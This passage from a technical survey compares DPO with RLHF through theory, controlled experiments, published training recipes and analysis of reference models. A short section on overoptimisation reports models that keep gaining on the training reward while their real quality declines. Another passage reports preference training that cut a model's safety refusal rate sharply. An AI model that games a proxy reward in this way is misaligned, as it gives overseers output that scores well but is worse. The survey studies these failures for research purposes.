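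When the best linear reward differs from the true one by up to ε_app, the RLHF bound includes an extra constant, 2ε_app, that no amount of data removes. Nika and colleagues show that DPO's extra term is at most β times a KL divergence between policies, so it shrinks if β falls as data accumulate and the divergence stays bounded. However, they assume that the policy class contains the regularised optimum. In Shi and colleagues' example with the restricted policy, DPO's shortfall from the tilted policy approaches 1/3 as β goes to zero, so tuning β can't remove the shortfall.

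DPO may need more data even when the reward and policy classes are both adequate and have the same number of features. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which only k of the first token's d features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. In the policy, the first token's probabilities also depend on what is likely to follow, which makes all d features relevant. The squared error in the estimated reward differences is of order (k log d)/n for the reward model and at least of order d/n for DPO. For k = 100 and d = 10,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 11.

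This advantage requires an estimator that searches over all sets of k features, which is infeasible at that size. For a practical estimator, Shi and colleagues prove an error of order √(k log d/n). This is smaller than d/n only if n is below about d²/(k log d), but the lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d². The theorem therefore doesn't show that a reward model trained with the practical estimator has an advantage.

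Small experiments match the main predictions. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) on safety preferences and used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF with the true reward beat online DPO when the policy was restricted. Online DPO won when the reward model was restricted and the whole policy was trainable. With both restricted, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to that particular reward model being weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. Each experiment used three random seeds.

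## Training experiments that change one factor at a time

The proofs suggest several reasons why DPO might fall short, including unbounded implicit rewards, stale data and a policy class that is too small. Researchers test which of these matter for language models by training models that differ in one respect and comparing the results. These comparisons rarely isolate a single factor, because new responses often come with extra labels and a new loss term usually changes how close training keeps the model to its reference. The models are also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments from before 2025 are best read as early evidence.

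### A KL penalty on fresh responses

Song and colleagues limit the reverse KL with a DPO variant called Hybrid Preference Optimization. Each training step computes the DPO loss on stored pairs. It also draws two new responses to each prompt from the current model, which need no labels, and penalises the log-ratio of their probabilities under the current model and the reference model.

The experiment used TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Both methods ran for one epoch at β = 0.05 and trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to a frozen network. GPT-4 judged the summaries of 600 posts. The figures are means over three random seeds.

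| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.17% | 0.16 | 44.90 |
| 1.4B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 46.44% | 0.37 | 27.07 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.39% | 2.43 | 68.95 |
| 2.8B | Hybrid Preference Optimization | 50.50% | 2.51 | 48.98 |

The fall in KL is far larger than the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is clearer for the larger model than for the smaller one, where it is only about twice its standard error.

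The KL figures also show how far these models are from the bounded-reward setting of the proofs. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilted policy's KL from the reference is at most R/β. At β = 0.05, a KL of 44.90 requires an R of at least 2.2, and a KL of 68.95 requires at least 3.4. Even with the added penalty, both models moved further from the reference than the tilted policy could for any reward between 0 and 1.

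The main rival explanation is stronger overall regularisation. Hybrid Preference Optimization adds a second penalty to a DPO loss with the same β, and a DPO run with a larger β might also have stayed closer to the reference. Without a sweep over β, the experiment can't separate the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of stronger regularisation. Training also took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their win rates are below those another paper reports for PPO, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

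The chat experiment with Hybrid Preference Optimization is harder to interpret because only the hybrid run included a penalty on long answers, so it differed from the DPO run in at least two factors. The experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after the hybrid method. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, the untrained model scored 8.10, DPO lowered the score to 7.75, and the hybrid method left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

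### New responses with an equal label budget

Online DPO usually gets more labels than offline DPO. Xiong and colleagues held the number fixed by using UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, in place of human labellers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with β = 0.1. The offline methods had 77,000 comparisons. Online DPO started with 25,000 and collected 52,000 more over three rounds, each time comparing responses from the current model with responses from the initial one.

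The table gives the judge's average reward on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on prompts from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 also compared each method with offline DPO on 100 prompts from the helpfulness dataset.

| Method | Reward, same dataset | Reward, UltraFeedback | GPT-4 wins and losses against DPO | Mean output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 | | |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | | 241 |
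| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 36–30 | 275 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 37–24 | 240 |
| Online DPO | 2.67 | 2.46 | 42–13 | 263 |

Multi-step RSO used no new labels from the judge, yet it achieved about 85% of online DPO's gain over offline DPO. This fits the idea that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same labels. Most of the benefit here came from training on new responses, and new labels added a little more.

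Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because Xiong and colleagues chose the offline DPO checkpoint by the judge's reward, a choice that favours this baseline. Length cannot explain the result for multi-step RSO, whose answers were as long as DPO's. Length may account for part of online DPO's gain, because its answers were 9% longer than DPO's and their length grew from 161 to 263 over the three rounds.

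The judge is a bigger concern, since the same model labelled the training data and scored the results. GPT-4 provides an independent check, but only on a small sample. If the methods were equally good, a split as lopsided as online DPO's 42 wins to 13 would occur less than once in a thousand times, and one as lopsided as multi-step RSO's 37 to 24 about once in eight. RSO's 36 to 30 is no evidence of a difference. On UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4 preferred multi-step RSO to DPO by 35 to 14. For online DPO on those prompts, one table in the paper gives a score of 0.59, but the counts in another work out to 0.52.

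A larger run by the same group included RAFT. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, online DPO overtook both RAFT and offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in its second round. After the third, it won 30.5% of comparisons, or 24.2% after adjustment for length, so longer answers produced a sizeable part of the raw score. The offline DPO baseline was an existing public model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs, so comparing it with online DPO changed both the responses and the source of the labels.

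Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison of on-policy and off-policy DPO in January 2026. For summarisation, they trained a small Pythia model, labelled pairs with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. In on-policy DPO, they drew and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, and the model's win rate and reward rose quickly. In off-policy DPO, they trained for five epochs on the pairs from the first round. Off-policy performance levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. The results are averages over five runs.

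However, this test did not hold the label budget fixed. By the end, on-policy DPO had trained on five times as many labelled pairs, which could explain some or all of the difference. The theorem on coverage improvement compares on-policy DPO with a learner that gets the same number of pairs from the initial model, and the experiment did not include that comparison.

Their chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and β = 0.05. It also included preference distillation, which replaces the binary label for which of two responses is preferred with a probability computed from the reward model's scores. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

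| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.97% | 31.97% |
| Off-policy, three epochs | 41.26% | 36.45% |
| On-policy, one round | 39.83% | 37.89% |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.16% | 41.38% |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.44% | 43.99% |

On-policy training did better with both losses, which makes it less likely that the advantage is specific to DPO. Still, off-policy DPO achieved more than two thirds of the on-policy gain. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the sampling error on each figure is close to two percentage points, and the paper reports no repeated training runs for this experiment.

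### Does coverage explain the gap?

If online training works because its data cover more responses, an offline run on the same data should do as well. Tang, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), using 770-million-parameter T5 models and four datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. Both the online and offline runs used the IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter preference model served as the labeller, relabelling every dataset and judging the trained models on 2,048 prompts.

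The offline arm trained directly on the relabelled pairs. The online arm first fitted a smaller preference model to those pairs, then used it to label responses that the policy drew during training. Both arms therefore got all their information about preferences from the same pairs. At equal KL from the starting model, the online arm generally won more often, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. Tuning favoured the offline arm, because Tang and colleagues pooled its runs over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths but ran the online arm at a single setting.

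They then saved every pair from the online run. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. Shuffling them does not change coverage, and mild shuffling did no harm. But on three of the four datasets, a model trained on more heavily shuffled pairs did little better than an ordinary offline model. On the fourth, the chatbot data, it came much closer to the online result.

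The coverage theorems assume that the loss is minimised exactly, in which case the order of the data does not matter. The effect of shuffling therefore suggests that incomplete optimisation matters too. But the experiments used IPO, whose optimum, unlike DPO's, depends on where the compared responses come from. This could also explain the effect, because the target moved with the policy in the online arm but was fixed in the shuffled arm. Tang and colleagues expect their findings to hold for DPO, but these runs do not test that.

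In another run, Tang and colleagues drew both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which was very good, and had the large preference model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. They say existing theory fails to predict this result, and conjecture that the reason is the theory's unrealistic assumption that the data cover every response.

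The analysis of missing responses does account for it. Comparisons among good responses don't determine how likely those responses should be as a group, compared with the mediocre ones the starting model usually writes, so the loss can reach its minimum while the model keeps writing mediocre responses. The analysis also fits the finding that offline training improved when the data came from a policy close to the starting model.

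Using larger policies did not close the gap between offline and online policies. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly and online policies under 50%, yet the online policies wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with the win rate.

### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss allows both responses in a pair to become less likely, and in practice they often do. This effect, called likelihood displacement, also appears outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell on a test set.

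The chosen response in a preference pair is only the better of the two. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO gradient step makes a response more likely when its true win rate in the data exceeds the rate the current model implies. DPO training can therefore correctly make a response less likely if it won one comparison but usually loses.

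Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to a better response, such as the unseen third response in Song and colleagues' linear example. (The reward weights printed in the paper make the first response best, but its conclusion requires the opposite order.) Song and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They labelled 10,000 pairs drawn from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of the data. Under both DPO and online reinforcement learning, the preferred responses in the data became less likely and the unseen best response became more likely.

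They also ran DPO on 500 responses that shared no features, with data covering only half of them. The unseen responses gained probability on average, although the data contained no information about their quality. This result must depend on the training set-up. If each response has its own score, the reference is uniform and training is plain gradient descent, every step raises one seen score and lowers another by the same amount. The sum of the exponentiated scores then cannot fall below its starting value, so no unseen response can become more likely than it was at the start.

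Harmful displacement can occur on a single prompt with one-word answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used prompts that ask a model to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO separately on each of ten randomly chosen prompts. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, while "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this shift was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes".

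The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector h, and each token's score is the inner product of h with that token's vector. Training on a pair moves h in the direction of the winning token's vector minus the losing token's vector. This changes the score of every token, including tokens that appear in no comparison.

Suppose the vectors for "No" and "Never" differ in a single coordinate, where "No" has 1, "Never" has 2 and "Yes" has −1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes that coordinate of h down. If it falls by 2, the score of "Never" drops by 4 and that of "No" by 2, while that of "Yes" rises by 2. If the probabilities were 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", they become about 0.135 for "No", 0.001 for "Never" and 0.864 for "Yes". The probability of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as intended,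 but the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they add up the vectors h over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. Pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores, which indicate that the two responses are similar, prevented the drop and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Because this experiment changed the training data directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation that such pairs contribute to the drop.

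In the one-token tests, displacement also occurred with IPO and without the initial fine-tuning, so neither the DPO loss nor that fine-tuning is needed to produce it. Conflicts between prompts cannot explain it either, because each test used only one prompt. The size of the drop in probability is less informative, because DPO has no finite optimum on a single pair with a one-sided label, and the drop therefore depends on how long training lasts. The tests also did not include RLHF, and a reward model built on the same vectors might overrate "Yes" in the same way.

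DPO can make a non-preferred response more likely even when it also raises the probability of the chosen responses. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. The training pairs left out the model's most likely response, which was not a preferred one. DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones, but the omitted response also became more likely. The test covers one small model and ten selected responses, so it shows that the effect can happen but does not show how common it is.

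A drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses is therefore a poor measure of harm. In Tang and colleagues' T5 experiments, online training also made the dataset's chosen responses less likely, though less sharply than offline training did, and the online models still improved. Whether training does harm depends on which responses become more likely, and checking that requires samples from the trained model.

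### Performance that peaks and then falls

In overoptimisation, a model keeps improving on its training objective while its true quality declines. Errors in implicit rewards can cause this, as can errors in reward models.

Tang and colleagues found that, in both the online and offline arms, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the starting model grew. In the online arm, part of the decline occurred because the smaller preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the data used to fit that preference model.

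Repeated passes over the same pairs can have a similar effect. When Song and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model for five epochs, DPO drifted further from the reference on held-out prompts than Hybrid Preference Optimization did. Off-policy DPO got worse after one epoch in Kim and colleagues' summarisation test. Huang and colleagues likewise found that DPO's win rate fell sharply between one and four epochs.

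But Xiong and colleagues found that their best offline DPO model often appeared after two or three epochs, well past the lowest validation loss, so validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop. In the chat experiment of Kim and colleagues, three off-policy epochs also gave a higher win rate than one on-policy round. The safe number of epochs evidently varies with the task and settings, so a comparison at a fixed number may test one method before its peak and another after it.

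### Tests of a policy class that is too small

Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO while varying the number of trainable parameters in Qwen3-0.6B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained only the last layer, a small adapter, the last 25%, 50% or 75% of the layers, or all of them, with 20 random seeds per setting. AuxDPO did better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. Accuracy tended to rise with the share of trainable layers, and AuxDPO often did better than DPO at the same share.

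In these tests, accuracy is how often the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one. This measures ranking, and in the T5 experiments ranking accuracy was a poor indicator of the quality of what a model wrote. The separate MMLU-Pro test avoids this problem because it scores the answers the model generates.

Some of AuxDPO's advantage over DPO on MMLU-Pro may come from a general effect, such as weaker pressure from noisy or one-sided labels, rather than from correcting misspecification. Neither IPO nor DPOP (a variant of DPO that penalises drops in the chosen response's likelihood) corrects misspecification. In the three-response simulation with uneven comparison counts, both moved the policy in the wrong direction, as DPO did. Yet with Llama-3.1-8B trained on UltraFeedback, IPO achieved 38% of AuxDPO's gain in accuracy over DPO, and DPOP achieved 46%.

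A more specific test would vary how often each kind of preference pair appears, because a misspecified DPO policy should change with those frequencies. Gopalan and colleagues varied them in their simulation but not in their language-model runs.

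## Published recipes and measurements of reference models

Developers who release a tuned model sometimes publish where the compared responses came from, which reference model they used and how heavily they penalised departures from it. These details show which assumptions of the theory hold in practice. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of DPO training. It covers open models from the Allen Institute for AI, in a Think version that reasons at length before answering and an Instruct version that answers directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose training includes a rejection-sampling stage.

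### Who writes the responses and who picks the winner

For Olmo 3 Think, the developers had Qwen3 32B write one response to each prompt and Qwen3 0.6B, which is about fifty times smaller, write the other. They counted the larger model's response as the winner without comparing the texts. They call this delta learning because it relies on the difference in quality within a pair. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

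DeepSeek first trained its model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then sampled from that checkpoint, kept about 600,000 correct reasoning responses and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). It fine-tuned on this mixture and ran reinforcement learning again. Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B follow the same plan, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The vision-language model in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) does too, and also uses a critic model to reject poor reasoning.

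The table also includes two research set-ups. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained on several good and bad responses per prompt. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a DPO run on the public preference data for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

| Recipe | Responses written by | Winner or selection rule | Reference model | β | Added loss | Data | Rounds |
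|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | larger model wins | own initial model | 5, length-normalised | none | 150,000 pairs (7B), 200,000 (32B) | one pass |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | mainly the same two models and a wider pool | larger model wins, or GPT-4.1 judges | own initial model | 5, length-normalised | none | 260,000 pairs | one pass |
| Leng and colleagues, fixed data | several models | reward model picks the top and bottom responses | frozen model | 2 to 15, length-normalised | supervised, weight 1 | up to 16 responses per prompt | one set of responses |
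| DPO run on OLMo 2 data | pool of models | judge model | own initial model | 5, length-normalised | none | 24,000 pairs | one set of responses |
| DeepSeek-R1 | own RL checkpoint | correct answers only | none in the loss | none | none | about 800,000 examples | one, between two RL stages |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | own RL checkpoint | answer check, critic, agreement between samples | none in the loss | none | none | several responses per query | one, between two RL stages |

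In none of the first four recipes does the reference model write all the compared responses, as many of the error bounds require.

### What delta learning optimises

Nobody judges the pairs in delta learning, yet the DPO derivation still applies to them. Let p(y) be the probability that the larger model writes y, and q(y) the probability that the smaller one does. If a pair consists of y₁ and y₂, either model could have written either response. The odds that the larger model wrote y₁ are p(y₁)q(y₂) to p(y₂)q(y₁), so the probability that y₁ is the winner is

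σ(log(p(y₁)/q(y₁)) − log(p(y₂)/q(y₂))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log(p(y)/q(y)) as the reward. Given unlimited pairs, full coverage and an unrestricted policy, ordinary DPO therefore converges to a policy proportional to

π_ref(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(1/β).

The formula shows how training on preference pairs can improve a model that imitation would make worse. Suppose the larger model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the smaller one 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the reference model 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Imitating the larger model would lower C from 0.6 to 0.5, but DPO at β = 1 raises it to 0.74. The Olmo 3 developers also found that further supervised training on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse, while preference training that paired the same responses with Qwen3 0.6B's made it better.

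The reward includes any trait that distinguishes the larger model's writing, such as length, whether or not it is wanted. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs, the preferred response was at least 564 tokens longer than the other. The developers therefore capped the difference at 100 tokens in their chat and multi-turn data. The reward can also be far larger than the proofs allow. If the two models' log-probabilities differ by 0.5 per token on average, a 500-token response has a reward of 250, and nearly every label is certain.

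The Olmo 3 developers published a rare comparison of preference data. Their starting checkpoint averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| Newer response models and newer GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always as the loser | 57.4 |
| Delta learning alone | 57.6 |
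| Delta learning and GPT-judged pairs | 60.4 |

Using better models to write and judge the responses did not improve results until the developers made the losing responses worse. They suggest that the newer models were all so good that the responses in each pair differed little in quality. But the benefit of delta learning may not carry over to other models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used pairs from the same two Qwen models in several other settings, and average scores changed by only −0.1% to +0.7%.

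### One label per pair

If a judge scores a set of responses and the developer pairs the best with the worst, the higher-scoring response is always labelled as preferred. Because the labels never go the other way, the DPO loss has no finite minimiser.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, point out that a single label also hides whether both responses were good, both were bad, or one was much better. They use the difference g between the two responses' ratings in two ways. ML-RDPO adds a squared error to the DPO loss, which for an implicit reward gap u becomes

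−log σ(u) + (g − u)²/(2V),

where V is the variance of the rating errors. With g = 1 and V = 1, the minimum is at u ≈ 1.23 even if the label is always the same.

RDPO instead subtracts a multiple of g inside the logistic function. With accurate ratings and Bradley–Terry labels, this counts the reward twice, once at weight β and once at a second weight β₁. The optimum is the tilted policy for weight 1/(1/β + 1/β₁), which is smaller than β, so RDPO weakens the KL penalty. Its loss still has no finite minimiser when labels are one-sided.

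Viano and colleagues prove that accurate ratings remove a factor exponential in the reward range from the error bound. In their tests on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO had the best average win rate and ML-RDPO the second best, ahead of DPO and IPO. Since RDPO came first, a finite minimum can't fully explain the gains.

### Length-normalised log-probabilities

The original DPO loss sums log-probabilities over all tokens of a response. Olmo 3's loss divides each log-ratio by the response's length |y|, so its weight is β/|y| instead of β. At β = 5, a 500-token response has a weight of 0.01. For any response longer than 50 tokens, the weight is below the 0.1 that *OLMo* (2024) lists for the first model in the series. Substituting 0.01 for β in the theory's coverage bound, exp(1/β), gives about 10^43.

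Length-normalised DPO with β = 5 has become common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets on eight models and uses this setting for seven of them. Length normalisation is specific to this variant, although the paper describes it as inherent to the DPO objective.

Normalisation also changes the optimum. With Bradley–Terry labels, unlimited data and full coverage, the policy must satisfy

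log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = |y| · (r(x, y) − c)/β,

where the constant c makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. This is the tilted policy only if all responses to a prompt have the same length. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to three responses: a good one of 100 tokens, a good one of 200 tokens and a bad one of 100 tokens. If the good ones have reward 1 and the bad one has reward 0, ordinary DPO at a small β gives the two good responses about 50% each. The normalised loss at β = 5 gives the short one 43% and the long one 57%.

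The practical case for normalising is that a small change per token adds up over a long response, so a model can reduce the summed loss by learning about length instead of quality. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) normalises for this reason, since length alone would otherwise separate 447 of its 647 pairs. Normalising plausibly avoids this shortcut, but it does not preserve the equivalence with RLHF.

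### An added supervised loss

Many recipes add a multiple α of −log π_θ(y_w|x) to the DPO loss. This term rewards a high probability for the preferred response, so it pulls the policy towards the distribution of winners in the data. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2 and the pairs come from the reference model, they make up about 35%, 34% and 30% of the winners. The tilted policy at β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.529, whereas minimising the combined loss with α = 1 lowers this to about 0.35.

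The added term also affects responses whose probabilities the comparisons don't determine. If a response C never appears in the data, the term pushes its probability towards zero, which is safe if C is nonsense but harmful if C is the best response.

Leng and colleagues found the term important for stability. Without it, the implicit rewards of preferred responses fell substantially for all four of their group losses, and several runs collapsed after initial gains. When they trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to mathematics problems, adding the term raised DPO's average score from 43.5 to 45.7.

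The group losses use all the good and bad responses to a prompt. The all-pairs version, which averages the DPO loss over every good–bad pair, has the same expected gradient as DPO on a random pair but less noise, so it need not change the target. The table gives scores averaged over all benchmarks for runs in which several other models wrote the responses. The DPO and all-pairs runs include the supervised term.

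| Starting model | Before training | Supervised training on good responses | DPO, one random pair | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 39.0 | 42.7 | 48.5 | 52.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 47.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 | 59.6 |

Leng and colleagues describe group training as consistently better than training on single pairs, but none of their group losses beat DPO on the overall average for Gemma. In the same table, training on good responses alone did worse for all three models, which suggests that the bad responses are useful. This advantage almost disappeared when Qwen3-4B wrote its own responses, where supervised training on correct answers scored 43.1 and DPO without the supervised term scored 43.5.

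### Stopping early

The Olmo 3 developers train for one pass and tune the number of preference pairs. The best number varied by task. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic benchmark rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, were still rising at that point.

With one-sided labels, how far the model moves from the reference depends on when training stops as well as on β. At β = 5 and 500 tokens per response, an implicit reward gap of 1 means that the log-ratio of the two responses has shifted by 100. A developer who doubles the dataset or raises the learning rate may therefore also let the model move further from the reference.

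### Selecting responses for supervised training

With a right-or-wrong reward, keeping every correct response gives exact samples from the small-β optimum whose reference is the generating model. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek then restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base to train on the selected responses, rather than continuing from the checkpoint that had written them. Hy-Embodied-VLM also restarts from its pre-training checkpoint. In both cases the fine-tuned model imitates the selected responses, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point.

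DeepSeek had used a similar method before. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training expert models for separate domains and rejection-sampling their outputs to build the final model's fine-tuning data.

A small number of draws n distorts the mix of prompts more than it distorts the answers to any one prompt. With 16 draws, a problem the model solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one correct answer, while a problem it solves 1% of the time has a 15% chance. If the developer keeps all correct answers, a problem with a 50% success rate contributes on average 50 times as many examples as one with a 1% success rate. The theory assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, but this selection shifts training towards easy prompts. Hy-Embodied-VLM favours queries on which the samples agree, which has the same effect.

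Keeping one randomly chosen correct answer per prompt reduces this imbalance without changing the distribution of answers to a solved prompt. Keeping the answer that a critic scores highest instead changes that distribution, because the target becomes best-of-n under the critic.

### Choosing, updating or removing the reference

The Olmo 3 developers used their own initial model as the reference, although Qwen models generated much of the data. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the reference on the preferred responses when the model that generated the data is unavailable. Following that advice would have had a drawback for Olmo 3 Think, because fine-tuning the model on Qwen3 32B's responses made it worse.

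Some methods update the reference during training. Trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), by Gorbatovski and colleagues, repeatedly moves it towards the current policy. DeepSeek also updated the reference in reinforcement learning, replacing it every 400 steps and using a KL weight β of 0.001. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, ran for 10,400 steps, which is 26 periods of 400. In theory, k rounds that each reach their exact optimum divide β by k, so if every period had done so, the effective weight would have fallen to about 0.00004. When the reference is updated this way, the penalty limits how fast the model moves but not its total distance from the original reference.

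SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, removes the reference model and compares length-normalised log-probabilities under the policy alone. Removing the reference from the ordinary DPO loss is equivalent to using one that gives every response the same probability, so the exact optimum is proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). For text, this policy would almost always produce nonsense. At β = 0.1, a response with reward 1 is about 22,000 times as likely as a nonsense string with reward 0, but there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. With length normalisation and β = 2, the good response is e^50, or about 10^22, times as likely, which is still far too small a ratio. SimPO's models must therefore stay coherent because they start from a good model, train briefly and generalise well, not because of the objective's optimum.

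### When the reference favours the rejected response

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. They used the UltraFeedback training pairs and three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a fine-tuned model and a model already preference-tuned with SimPO. The share of such pairs was lower for stronger reference models, but it was still about 45% for the SimPO model. Yang and colleagues report nearly the same share for another instruction-tuned model.

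A reference whose probabilities were unrelated to the labels would give the rejected response the higher probability about half the time, so 45% means weak agreement with the labels, not systematic opposition to them. Yuan and colleagues also summed log-probabilities without normalising for length, so a reference can give the rejected response the higher probability simply because it is shorter. If each token has probability one half, 100 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by about 69.

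Like Yang and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues object that DPO's gradient weakens too soon on such pairs. They call this premature satisfaction. Let Δ_θ be the trained model's log-probability for the winner minus that for the loser, and Δ_ref the same difference for the reference. The gradient weight is then σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)). If β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1, the weight is only 0.12, although the model still gives the loser a higher probability than the winner.

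At β = 0.01, the value used in their main controlled test, the effect is much milder, and the same margins give a weight of 0.495. The weight falls to 0.12 only when the model's log-ratio has moved about 200 from the reference's, which is possible only for long responses.

Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, replaces Δ_ref by zero whenever it is negative:

−log σ(β(Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref))).

The method is unrelated to Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization. If the reference model gives the winning response a higher probability than the losing one, the loss is the same as DPO's. Otherwise the loss omits the reference, and training keeps pushing until the policy itself gives the winner a much higher probability than the loser.

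In the controlled test, DPO and Hybrid-DPO started from the same Llama-3-8B model and used the same reference model and settings. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% for DPO, 26.1% for DPO with a tuned supervised term, and 28.8% for Hybrid-DPO. The share of held-out pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one rose from 55.9% to 60.4%.

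The paper's main results also use a SimPO-trained model as the reference and a fixed margin that the winner has to exceed. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | Hybrid-DPO with both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned from base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
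| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned from base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

In the third row, clipping alone accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points that separate Hybrid-DPO from DPO. This clipping-only version scores below both SimPO and TR-DPO. Most of the remaining gain comes from the stronger reference, without which the full method drops to 29.3%.

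### Is the weaker gradient a fault?

The weaker gradient is correct under the RLHF objective, because the KL penalty limits how far a reward advantage should shift the log-ratio. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF's optimum can also leave the preferred response less likely than the other.

Hybrid-DPO solves a different problem rather than solving that one faster. In the earlier two-response test case, with β = 1, a reference log-ratio of −3 and a reward gap of 1, the RLHF optimum gives the better response 12% of the time. With Bradley–Terry labels, the policy that minimises the Hybrid-DPO loss gives it 64% of the time. That policy scores −0.68 on the RLHF objective, well below even the unchanged reference.

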